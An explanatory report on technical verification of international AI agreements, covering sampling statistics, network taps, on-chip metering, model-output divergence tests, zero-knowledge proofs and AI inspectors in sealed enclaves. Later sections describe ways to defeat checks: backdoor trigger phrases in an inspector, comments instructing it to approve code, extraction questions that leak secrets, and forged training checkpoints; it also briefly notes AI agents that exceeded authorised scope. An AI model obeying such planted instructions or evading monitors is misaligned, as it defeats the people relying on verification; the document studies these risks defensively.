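If a fraction q of all records is false, a verifier who checks n records at random will find at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n. When one record in 1,000 is false, about 3,000 checks are enough for a 95% chance of detection, whatever the data centre's size. This is why Cankaya expects the work of random sampling to stay small as data centres grow.

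But in a large data centre, one record in 1,000 can mean millions of requests. Cankaya's example is a fleet of 200,000 chips that handles about 17 billion requests a day. Even if 3,000 checks in a day found no violations, the fleet could still have handled up to 17 million forbidden requests, the full-time work of about 200 chips. Suppose a government needed only 500 forbidden requests, for example to get help with a weapon design. For a 95% chance of catching one, the verifier would have to check about 100 million requests that day. Random sampling is therefore poor at finding rare violations, however serious, though it is good at finding those that take up a noticeable share of the fleet.

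The formulas also assume that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect false records only half the time, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

### When does cheating stop paying?

A check can prevent cheating without catching every violation. Cankaya takes the idea of a "covert adversary" from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, meaning an opponent that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it. A check deters such an opponent when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the gain from cheating.

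Suppose a government would gain 10 from a violation and lose 100 if caught. To deter it, the chance of detection has to exceed 10%. If the verifier checks one record in 1,000, that takes about 105 false records. A government that needed only 50 would go ahead, because its expected loss would be about 5. If it needed 100 a day for a month, it would face a 95% chance of getting caught, and its expected loss would far exceed its gain.

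The condition favours the verifier in one respect, because the verifier needs to catch a cheat only once. But the penalty depends on politics rather than on the tap. For example, losing the INF Treaty may not have been much of a penalty for a Russian government that wanted the missiles the treaty banned.

Deterrence also assumes that whoever breaks the rules cares about getting caught. A commenter on Cankaya's draft pointed out that this may not be true of an AI system acting against its owner's wishes.

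### Malfunction or cheating?

A check in the sealed room can go wrong in several ways, which mean different things. If the prover can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match its commitment, the prover has failed the check outright. If the data matches but recomputation gives a different result, the prover may have lied about the job, or a chip may have made an error. If the three sets of computers disagree with one another, nothing leaves the room, and any of them may be at fault.

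Cankaya wants both sides to test the system beforehand, so they know which false alarms to expect, and to agree on a series of steps that reveal more and more information until they can establish the cause of a mismatch. The draft doesn't specify the steps. An obvious first step is to run the job again. If the mismatch disappears, the equipment in the sealed room was probably at fault. If all three sets of computers keep getting the same wrong result, the verifier could ask for other jobs from the same chip. A faulty chip would probably spoil some ordinary jobs too, whereas a false declaration might affect only the jobs the prover had a reason to hide.

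The number of mismatches is also evidence. Suppose honest errors affect one record in 1,000, so that 3,000 checks a day produce about three mismatches. If the prover falsified another record in 1,000, there would be about six. Six mismatches in one day wouldn't prove cheating, because honest errors alone would produce six or more about one day in twelve. But over 30 days, the verifier would expect about 90 mismatches from honest errors and 180 with the cheating, and honest errors alone would almost never produce 180. Counting wouldn't expose a prover that needed to falsify only a handful of records.

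Another commenter thought that a cheat could exploit this by staying within the normal error rate, because a verifier used to frequent false alarms would start ignoring them. The commenter considered attribution the least developed part of the proposal, which seems right. The risk is greatest where the check involves judgement, such as whether a conversation amounts to forbidden weapons research, because people can dispute the answer even when the recomputation is perfect.

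False alarms can endanger the prover too, because the verifier could program its computers to disagree deliberately and leak one bit of secret information with each unexplained disagreement. The two sides would therefore have to agree on how many such faults to tolerate before investigating.

Harack and colleagues suggest using human assessors when automatic checks can't settle a dispute. An assessor would study the records inside a secure building and send out only one bit of information, compliant or not. Because the assessor would remember the records, they might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case, they might have to live in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues consider unworkable in most situations.

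### Putting the checks inside the chip

AI chips could record their own work instead. Recent ones already have some of the necessary features, which is why secure enclaves can run on them. Harack and colleagues describe one system in which these features produce the commitments and another in which network equipment does. A government could use the existing features fairly soon, though only on chips that have them. It could also use both systems at once, so a cheater would have to defeat two kinds of hardware.

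New chip features would take much longer to deploy than methods that use existing records and signals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale from currently deployable to speculative. Cloud companies' billing records are deployable now. So is software that recognises AI training from power use and other signals, at least when the owner cooperates. One such program was 95% accurate across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work.

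A meter inside the chip that counts its operations would be far more useful for a treaty, but it still requires R&D. Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of tiny circuits spread across the chip could each stop it from working once it had used up its allowance. Ten thousand of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, but none would have a protective casing.
- A separate processor in a sealed case could watch everything that enters and leaves the chip. It would be easier to protect, but if it failed or someone broke into it, the whole check would fail.
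- The chip's existing performance counters could do the job cheaply. However, engineers designed them for finding bugs, and the owner can reach them through the chip's own software.

Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such on-chip features, and another four years before enough chips have them. Harack and colleagues think that equipment outside the chip might take only several months of focused work to develop. It can also use older, simpler manufacturing methods, which are easier for both sides to inspect. This is a strong reason to start with add-on monitors, though the estimate of several months is for devices that nobody has yet tested against a determined government.

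Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature. The paper recommends aiming for hardware that shows when someone has tampered with it, as nuclear inspectors' seals do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic.

### A jointly verified data centre

Cankaya's sealed room would be inside the prover's own data centre. Harack and colleagues prefer a separate building, which they call a neutral mutually verified data centre. A third country or an international body would run it. The prover and verifier would both inspect the hardware and control what goes in and out. Each side could also keep the right to erase or destroy everything in the building that stores data, in case of an attack.

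A single neutral building would be easier to guard than a sealed room in every data centre. It would also reduce the advantage of a host government, which could break the agreement and seize any equipment on its own territory. But the prover would have to send its most sensitive data abroad. Cankaya's arrangement avoids that but would mean protecting more rooms. Neither arrangement has clearly solved the security problem. Harack and colleagues think construction could start at once but acknowledge that parts of the problem have no publicly known solution.

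The two sides could eventually also do ordinary AI work in neutral buildings. Records would then never have to leave the site to be checked, and a government that left the agreement would lose access to its chips there. If both sides moved chips in gradually and at the same pace, each would have more to lose by cheating. This arrangement goes well beyond verification, and each government would have to give up control of some of its computing power.

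### Six layers

Baker and colleagues would not rely on any one of these methods. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement alone:

| Layer | What it does | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security features in chips | Record what each chip does | Hard to secure, and may require new chips |
| Network taps | Compare data sent between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips |
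| Analog sensors | Estimate total computing from signs such as power use, and compare it with the declared total | Unsolved technical problems, and a need for trusted computers to do the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Encourage staff to report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between staff accounts | Depends on how well people can lie |
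| National intelligence | Collects evidence from spies, hacking and intercepted signals | Other countries find it hard to verify |

If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. But Baker and colleagues describe the layers as only "largely" independent. Taps and sensors, for example, may both send their evidence to the same trusted computers, so an attacker who compromised those computers could defeat both.

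Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programmes without new technology, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until much more research and testing has been done. An agreement in the near term would therefore rely most on interviews and whistleblowers, whose effectiveness is hard to predict.

### The first pilots

Many of the parts for a network tap already exist. According to Cankaya, the German stock exchange used 60 devices to copy and time-stamp its network traffic, because regulators require accurate records. Other researchers have built equipment that removes hidden messages from traffic at 100 billion bits a second, the speed of a typical data-centre link. But Cankaya and colleagues have not built their complete tap, and their software simulation ran at only about 39 million bits a second. They think a small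 team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months with one AI server, one tap and one server for the checks.

Two companies are now testing parts of such a system on real AI hardware. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), on the blog of the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes both projects. Amodo is connecting network taps to a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and combining the taps with a test of whether the recorded answers match the declared model. It is also working on packet commitments, power measurements and memory wiping.

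Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the checks, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including the failures. This matters because a company testing its own product has a reason to choose easy attacks.

The post gives no results from either project. Even a successful test on a few racks would not show whether guards could keep hidden cables and radios out of a building with 100,000 chips. But it could give the first measurements of how often honest work triggers an alarm, which both sides would need before they could agree on how to respond to alarms.

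## How can an outsider tell which model was run or trained?

Suppose a company declares that a certain model answered a million requests last week. The verifier has picked a sample of the recorded requests and answers, and a sealed room holds the declared weights. The verifier can run the sampled requests through the model again and compare the answers, but they often differ from the recorded ones even if the company was honest.

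### Why honest answers differ

The cause is rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips add up long lists of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many requests they are handling.

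The differences are tiny, but they can change an answer because a language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding error can decide which one the model writes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a model with 235 billion weights. The model was set to always pick the most likely token, yet it produced 80 different answers.

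### Scoring the divergence

Karvonen and colleagues designed DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", to work despite this noise. The verifier doesn't ask the model to write the answer again. Instead, it feeds the request and the recorded answer through a trusted copy of the model, which shows what the copy would have written next at every position. An early difference therefore can't spoil the rest of the comparison. Reading an answer this way is also often three to five times faster than writing one. The test works as follows:

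1. The copy gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well it fits.
2. The verifier adds a random number to each score. Models do this anyway to vary their answers, and they generate the random numbers from a starting value called a seed. A verifier who knows the seed can add exactly the same numbers.
3. The token with the highest total is the one the verifier expects.
4. The divergence is that total minus the total of the recorded token, so it is zero if the two tokens are the same.
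5. The verifier caps extreme values, averages the divergence over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

If the expected token has a total of 12.40 and the recorded one has 12.37, the divergence is 0.03, which rounding could easily explain. A divergence of 3 would be much more suspicious. More than 98% of tokens usually match exactly, so most of the evidence comes from the few that don't.

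Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using 2,000 prompts and answers of up to 512 tokens. They ran each model honestly on different hardware, then changed one thing at a time. In one case they stored the weights with 4 bits each instead of 16, which makes a model cheaper to run and usually somewhat worse. The table shows how well the test separated altered runs from honest ones while keeping false alarms below 1%. The results are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, with honest runs from more than one type of chip. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

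| What changed | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The random seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights stored with 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Saved data about earlier tokens stored with 8 bits | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Temperature (the amount of randomness) raised from 1.0 to 1.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the company, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect even the temperature change.

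The test requires no extra computing from the company, but the company has to reveal its seeds and its method of choosing tokens. The verifier has to run the model once over each sampled answer. A second version of DiFR needs only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights, because the company also saves a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal values. But the fingerprint would also match if the company produced the answer by other means, then ran the text through the declared model and saved the fingerprint from that run.

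All the altered runs started from the right model. A completely different model should be easier to spot than a 4-bit copy, but a lightly retrained one might not be, and that case might matter more for a treaty.

A high score also doesn't show what caused it. Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B to the public, and three diverged clearly from the reference. Two of those three were using an older prompt format, which probably explained much of the difference.

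### Where to set the threshold

Averaging over more tokens gives a more precise estimate of the mean but doesn't change the mean. Suppose honest runs average 0.01 and dishonest ones 0.03. With enough tokens, the verifier will almost certainly catch the dishonest runs if its threshold is 0.02, and almost certainly pass them if it is 0.04.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) reports tests on a system that answers factual questions. The verifier asked the model the same question up to five more times and measured how far the recorded answer was in meaning from the new ones. A distance threshold of 0.608 accepted 44 of 45 honest pairs of answers and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But a confident false answer to the right question passed in 26 of 29 trials with one re-run, and in 27 of 29 with five. One such answer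 reversed the order of two Civil War battles, yet its distance was only 0.115.

Honest answers typically differed by just 0.088, so a false answer could differ by much more than that and still pass. Alimoğlu then set a separate threshold for each question, based on how much the five new answers differed from one another. This caught 19 of the 29 false answers and rejected none of 15 honest ones. With only three re-runs, it rejected three honest answers. These are small trials by one researcher, and they compare meanings rather than tokens, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how well DiFR works.

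But DiFR has the same weakness. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, honest runs on a different software package had an average raw divergence of 0.06, while the 4-bit model on the usual software averaged 0.05. Karvonen and colleagues left the other package out of their main baseline because it diverged too much. In a treaty, both sides would have to agree on which chips and software count as honest. A government that wanted room to cheat could ask for a long list, citing convenience, and every addition might raise the threshold for flagging a run.

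### Exact matches after all

Nobody needs to negotiate a threshold if the verifier can demand an exact match. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that it usually can, because most of the apparent noise comes from conditions that nobody wrote down. On NVIDIA chips with standard software, repeated runs were identical to the last bit when these five things stayed the same:

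- the type of chip;
- the weights, in the exact number format used;
- the versions of the software;
- the way the model was split across chips;
- the number of requests processed together, known as the batch size.

The exceptions were some models with weights stored as integers, which ran on software that added numbers in whatever order they arrived. Of the five conditions, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per step.

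The verifier may not need the same chips that ran the model. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several NVIDIA chips. In a test on part of a model with 4 billion weights, all 71 million intermediate values matched the chip's. Cankaya's estimates imply that about 30 server processors, or somewhat more, could check 3,200 average-length requests a day for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token.

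Exact matching prevents messages from being hidden in rounding differences. It might also reveal a secret request that the chips processed alongside declared ones, because changing the batch size usually changes the rounding. But some developers now use software that gives the same result for any batch size. This makes answers easier to reproduce but also removes the evidence of a secret request, so a treaty might have to require software whose results depend on batch size.

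Cankaya tested the method only on inference, and only on NVIDIA chips. It also requires the prover to bring its custom software into the sealed room along with its weights. But if the method works beyond these conditions, a verifier would have little reason to accept a statistical test from a government that could have kept the necessary records.

### Re-running parts of a training run

Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, but a verifier could repeat parts of it. Scher and Thiergart credit this idea partly to Yonadav Shavit, who proposed in 2023 that developers keep a training transcript. A transcript contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The developer commits to the transcript. The verifier picks a segment at random, loads the checkpoint at its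 start, trains on the declared data and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. If the transcript has 100 segments, repeating five takes about 5% of the original compute.

Tolerance for rounding is a problem here too, because forgers have beaten earlier schemes by inventing checkpoints so close together that the gaps between them passed for rounding errors. Also in 2023, Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed two further checks. One requires the developer to derive the initial weights and the data order from a random seed it can't choose, which stops it from starting with weights it has already trained on something else.

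The other check relies on a model doing slightly better on examples it has just seen than on similar ones it hasn't, an advantage that fades as training continues. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the data declared for the segment before it, the developer probably didn't train on that data. The verifier only has to run the model, which takes much less compute than training it. In experiments on models with up to about a billion weights, these checks caught the forgeries known from earlier research.

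The memory check can show that the model was trained on the declared data, but it is much worse at showing that nothing else was used. A developer could add a few examples that teach the model a hidden behaviour. Re-running the segment that contains them exactly as before would expose them, but a verifier who re-runs 10 of 1,000 segments has only a 1% chance of picking that segment. Some training software also still adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, which rules out an exact match. According to Cankaya, alternatives to such software exist and leading developers already prefer them.

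A transcript also does not cover work done outside it. The developer could copy the final weights and continue training them elsewhere. It could also train on text written by an undeclared model. The transcript would then be accurate but would omit all the compute that went into that other model. Only a check on the chips could reveal either.

If a treaty only bans large training runs, the verifier may not need transcripts. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting how much data can enter and leave each group of chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data freely within their group, while their outside connection could carry text but had far too little capacity for training across many groups. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to the code. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate, one group could supply about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in ninety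 days. This is well below a limit of 10^25 FLOP but would exceed a much stricter one.

### Proofs that hide the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the verifier's equipment does not need to handle the weights, because the prover generates the proof alone and sends only that.

Such proofs work because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Language models mostly multiply large grids of numbers. To check that grids A and B multiply to give C, a verifier can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For grids of 10,000 by 10,000, this takes about 300 million multiplications instead of a trillion, and it will almost certainly catch an error anywhere in C. Modern proof systems extend this kind of random check to every step of a model. The prover first commits to the weights, and random masking keeps the prover's messages from revealing anything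 about them.

These systems have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion weights. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 92.5 seconds on one chip to prove that a model with 32 billion weights processed 4,096 tokens. Across the models tested in *Sable*, proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the ordinary computation. Proving is still slow on general-purpose processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that it took 526 seconds for GPT-2 Large, an old and small model, with only 16 tokens of text.

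Sable is fast enough for random sampling. Four chips could produce 3,000 proofs in a day, for about $190 at Solberg's rate of 6.4 cents a proof. However, Sable does not hide the weights completely. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal them, so the system suits open models, whose weights are already public.

Anthropic's FlashProve does hide them. According to Solberg, it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion for each token. It proves about 111 tokens a second on one chip, so a 1,024-token text takes roughly nine seconds. By default, though, each proof checks only one token of the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a proving time per chip of 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-chip server needs to process the text.

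Both systems' proofs also need whole-number arithmetic, so the developers have to build a whole-number version of the model, which differs slightly from what companies normally run. In Sable's version of the 32-billion-weight model, the most likely token matches the original's at only 86% of positions. An honest company that served the original would therefore often be unable to prove its answers. It would have to serve the whole-number version to its customers, and the other side would need to know that it did.

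Song, an independent researcher, proposes checking the original computation instead, at random points and within a tolerance for rounding. But this again depends on a threshold, and at the default setting a company could skip just under half of the computation every time and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth would require 2,073 samples per answer instead of 315, and proving would take about 6.6 times as long. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds.

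*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes a faster method. The prover commits to all the values inside the model, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along one path through the network. But the proof has to include the weights on that path, so each proof reveals a small part of the model.

Proofs of training are less developed, and Ansari counts them among the least mature mechanisms. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports that proving the operations it covers takes 15.7 to 130.6 seconds per 512-token sample, on models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights. At the slowest rate, proving a trillion tokens of training would take about 8,000 years on the same equipment, so the method is only practical for spot checks.

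### What each method has shown

The table compares what these methods can support for models that a company has declared.

| Claim | Method | Evidence so far | Largest scale tested | What one must still trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The declared model wrote these answers | DiFR | Detected 4-bit weights within 1,000 tokens, but missed a small temperature change on mixed hardware | 30 billion weights | The copy of the weights, the seed and the choice of honest runs |
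| The declared model, software and chips produced exactly these numbers | Exact recomputation | Repeated runs matched to the last bit on NVIDIA chips, with a few exceptions | 4 billion weights for imitation in software, at least 30 billion for repeated runs | The place where the verifier's equipment handles the weights |
| A committed model produced this output, with its weights hidden | Zero-knowledge proof of inference | FlashProve takes about nine seconds per 1,024 tokens | 400 billion weights | The cryptography, its software, and that customers get the whole-number version |
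| The developer trained the model on the declared data | Training transcript | Caught known forgeries, but is weak against small additions | About 1 billion weights | The place where the verifier re-runs segments |
| The declared training computation is correct, with the weights hidden | Zero-knowledge proof of training | Up to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample | 13 billion weights | The cryptography, and that the samples represent the whole run |
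| These chips did not take part in a large training run | Limits on data links | A proposal | None | Inspectors who can rule out hidden cables |

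## Could an AI system serve as the inspector?

The methods described so far can settle exact questions, such as whether a declared model produced a recorded output. Enforcing an agreement may also involve questions that require interpretation. If two governments ban research on new training algorithms, for example, somebody has to read a laboratory's code and decide whether it counts as banned research. A human inspector could do this but would remember the laboratory's secrets. An AI inspector could read the same material in a sealed room and report one agreed finding, and the two sides could then erase its memory.

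### The sequence

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, argue that a capable model could take the place of the trusted third party that rivals usually lack. Combined with commitments, their arrangement would work like this for the research ban:

1. Both sides agree on a model, a written question, the material the model may receive and the answers it may give. Here the permitted answers are "compliant", "violation" and "unclear".
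2. They load the model into the sealed room, and each side checks its fingerprint to make sure nobody has swapped it.
3. The laboratory loads its code and experiment logs. Ordinary software compares them with the commitments the laboratory made earlier, so it can't substitute cleaner records.
4. The model reads the material and answers the question.
5. A separate, simple device releases the answer only if it is one of the three.
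6. The operators wipe the memory and cut the power.

The verifier never holds the code and so cannot copy it. It receives only the finding, which is one of three answers and therefore carries at most about 1.6 bits of information.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that programmers can write code that retains nothing beyond what the job requires, and that both sides can inspect it down to the byte. Nobody can limit or check a human inspector's memory that way. This is a strong argument for the device in step 5 but a weaker one for the model, because both sides can confirm every byte of the model's weights and still not know how it will judge a particular file.

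Erasing the memory is also difficult. According to Shumailov and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no mechanism to ensure that all data is erased between jobs, so operators would have to isolate the chips and switch them off and on. The researchers imagine a chip built to run a single model. Both sides would X-ray it and compare it with its blueprints, then run it inside a cage that blocks radio signals.

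### Questions without a formula

Cryptographic proofs need an exact rule, which exists for "Did this run use more than 10^25 FLOP?" but not for "Is this a new training algorithm?" Shumailov and colleagues accept that the lack of an exact rule limits their own method too. Without a precise definition of the correct answer, nobody can prove that the model will give it, so confidence has to come from testing.

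One example from Shumailov and colleagues is a regulator that wants to know whether a company stores passwords insecurely. The model reads the company's code and database and can output only "yes" or "no". Another of their examples would have been useful in the Google trial, where some of the company's code went unchecked. A model that both sides trusted could have read that code inside the enclave and reported whether it might leak the evaluator's prompts. Shumailov and colleagues call this a "soft guarantee".

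*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* ranks automated review among the best ways to monitor laboratories that have declared themselves. Automated review could also make secret laboratories less useful. A government might test new algorithms on a small hidden cluster, then want to use its large, monitored data centres for the full training run. An AI inspector that read all the training code on the monitored chips might then detect the undeclared algorithms, but it would miss a project run entirely on hidden chips.

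Conventional test software could do some of this work, but its designers have to foresee what a cheat will try. Baker and colleagues note that human and AI auditors can instead design each new test based on the last result. They think it is unclear when AI auditors will be capable and reliable enough.

### Agents that bargain over secrets

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which an inventor has to reveal an idea to sell it, but a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller et al., 2025) proposes that each side send an AI agent into an enclave, where the inventor's agent reveals the idea and the two agents bargain. If both accept, the enclave releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise, it deletes everything. Suppose an invention is worth $10 million with the buyer's investment and $4 million without it. In the paper's model, the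 agents settle on $7 million, which splits the gain evenly.

Because enclaves can fail, the inventor would split the secret among several providers so that it takes k of them to reconstruct it. Suppose the secret is worth V, each conspirator has a chance p of getting caught, and the penalty is C. Conspiracy doesn't pay if

(1 − p)^k × V/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)^k] × C.

If each of three providers has a 30% chance of detection and faces a $100 million penalty, the scheme protects secrets worth up to about $575 million. That might reassure a company, but a government that wanted a rival's best model could value it at far more, and could shield providers on its own territory from any penalty.

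The theory also assumes that agents reveal their secrets when it is safe. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested ten models as sellers of ten inventions in 2,000 runs. Another model scored how much each seller revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything.

| What the researchers told the seller | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It was in an enclave | 0.45 |
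| It was in an enclave, and a security check passed | 0.47 |
| It was in an enclave, but the security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check, but they differed widely after a passed one. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. The experiment used no real enclave, so a false statement in the prompt made the models reveal more on average. A model cannot directly observe the hardware it runs on, so people or ordinary software have to check the enclave. Neither side should rely on an AI inspector to detect a problem with it.

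### How often would it be wrong?

Shumailov and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 1,000 random networks of 5 to 25 points, each with a proposed colouring, and asked whether any two linked points had the same colour. It was right only 35% of the time. When it approved a colouring it was usually correct (83%), but it approved just 14% of the valid ones. Newer models are far more capable, so these figures are weak evidence of what an AI inspector could do today. Gemini 1.5 Flash did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring, so an AI inspector should probably leave exact questions like this one to ordinary software.

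*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* reports tests of three models with 7 to 9 billion weights running in an enclave. The models answered questions about private documents and found what several parties' private collections had in common. With safeguards against leaks on, they scored between 0.62 and 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answers. Neither this test nor the puzzle involved a prover trying to hide a violation, so the results don't provide an error rate for a treaty inspector.

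An AI inspector would need a very low error rate. Suppose a laboratory makes 100,000 changes to its code in a year, and ten of them belong to a banned project. An inspector that catches 90% of banned changes and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones would flag nine banned changes and about 1,000 permitted ones. If the inspector gave only one verdict for the whole year, and a single flag counted as a violation, practically every honest laboratory would fail. For an honest laboratory to have a 95% chance of passing, the inspector could wrongly flag only about one change in two million.

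An inspector that read everything could catch the rare violations that random sampling misses. But Cankaya's fleet handles 17 billion requests a day, so an inspector that wrongly flagged one request in a million would raise 17,000 false alarms daily. Reading an answer is faster than writing one, but an inspector as large as the fleet's own model might still need a fifth to a third of the fleet's computing power. A smaller model could do a first pass, though it would probably be easier to fool.

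### Who built the inspector?

An American model might judge American code leniently even if no one intended it to. The two sides could test for this by submitting the same code twice, once with American file names and comments and once with Chinese ones, and comparing the findings. They could also plant violations in the code to measure how many the model misses.

A deliberate backdoor would be much harder to find. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that a rival who helps develop a verification tool could insert a backdoor and use it to feign compliance. In an AI inspector, the backdoor might be a phrase that always produces the answer "compliant". A vocabulary of 200,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10^26 five-token phrases, so random testing would almost certainly miss the backdoor. Designing the inspector jointly would give each side more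 chances both to look for a backdoor and to add one.

Alternatively, each side could bring its own inspector. Suppose each inspector misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of permitted changes, and that their errors are independent.

| Rule | Violations missed | Permitted changes flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One inspector decides | 10% | 1% |
| Either inspector can flag a change | 1% | About 2% |
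| Both must flag it | 19% | 0.01% |

If either inspector can flag a change, the verifier's inspector can make accusations at will, but if both must agree, the prover's inspector can veto any accusation. The two inspectors' errors may also be correlated, because rival companies train their models on much of the same public text.

The two sides could send disagreements to human assessors. But with these error rates, the inspectors would disagree about roughly 2,000 permitted changes a year, and each appeal would show a person some secret code, which the AI inspector was supposed to prevent. Human appeal is practical only if the inspectors rarely disagree or can settle most disagreements themselves, for example by running the disputed code.

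### Material written to mislead

The prover supplies everything the inspector reads, so it can try to deceive the inspector. It might spread a banned algorithm across several harmless-looking files, or add a comment containing an instruction to approve the code. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* predicts similar tricks against the software that would monitor what people ask AI models to do.

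Open weights make an AI inspector easier to fool. Shumailov and colleagues say that running the inspector in an enclave effectively requires an open model, because otherwise the two sides can't fully check what is running. But a prover with its own copy of the inspector can privately test disguises on it before the inspection. If each disguise independently has a 1% chance of working, a prover who tries 500 has about a 99% chance of finding at least one that does.

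Baker and colleagues describe the same dilemma for verification in general. Both sides can test public methods, but a cheater can study them too. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. For an AI inspector, the two sides might approve twenty models in advance and draw one at random on the day of the inspection. A disguise would then have to fool most of the twenty to be likely to succeed.

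The prover might also leave things out. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that a verifier has to know where the chips are and where the secret data originates, because a prover who chooses what to submit can offer decoys. Commitments made at the network cable help, but a design discussed on paper or tested on an undeclared computer would leave no commitment. An AI inspector could notice references to a missing experiment and ask for the records, as a good human auditor would. The agreement would have to allow such requests, since each one gives people outside some information about what the inspector has read.

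### What a short answer can leak

An enclave hides its contents from outsiders, but a model inside can still reveal them in its answers. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He attacked their own system with questions designed to extract secrets. Without extra protection, 49–100% of the answers revealed secrets. They then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer and rewrite it if necessary. This cut the figure to 0–4%.

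Even a 4% leak rate is too high for an inspector that answers freely, because over 100 independent questions there would be a 98% chance of at least one leak. The checking model came from a different maker than the models it watched, but Duddu and He used the same type of model as the checker to judge whether secrets had leaked in paraphrase, so the judge might have missed the same leaks. The secrets were mostly details such as names, which Duddu and He had marked beforehand. A laboratory's most valuable secret might be an idea, which is harder to recognise.

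Limiting the inspector's answer to "compliant", "violation" or "unclear" prevents most of this. Its timing could still carry information, so Duddu and He made their models produce the same number of tokens every time and discarded the padding. They did not test attacks on the hardware. Harack thinks current enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but doubts they could withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

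A report that says only "violation" gives the verifier nothing to investigate, and the prover can dismiss it as an error. Baker and colleagues describe a compromise in which auditors may also release a fixed amount of detail, such as which part of a declaration deserves a closer look. Identifying one change out of 100,000 takes 17 bits, which is enough for the two sides to find the disputed code but reveals almost nothing about what it does.

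### Does the inspector need an inspector?

*Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* addresses the question of who verifies the verifier by proposing open code that both parties can audit, several independent mechanisms that a cheat would have to defeat together, and equipment that reveals tampering. These safeguards are better suited to verifying the sealed room than to verifying the judgement of the model inside it.

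Using AI to check AI shifts trust to the specifications, the documents that define what counts as correct. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes AI agents that build small programs to check the results of large ones, so that nobody has to trust the large ones. The agents also help to write the specifications. Independent reviewers found defects that the agents' own tests had missed. In a treaty, the specification would be the question put to the inspector. A better model wouldn't settle a disagreement between the two governments about what counts as a "new training algorithm".

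Rivals therefore still have to check the inspector, but an AI inspector is easier to check than a human one. They can test a model thousands of times before they rely on it and run the same copy again if they doubt a finding, neither of which is possible with a human auditor.

An inspector that answers one question and then shuts down is close to the bounded AI service that Drexler described in 2019. In *Security without Dystopia*, he adds that openness about how a monitoring system is designed, built and run can help rivals trust it. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents exceeded the scope that people had authorised. Those incidents are a reason not to rely on instructions alone to keep an AI system within its task, but they are weaker evidence against an inspector with no network connection and only three possible answers.

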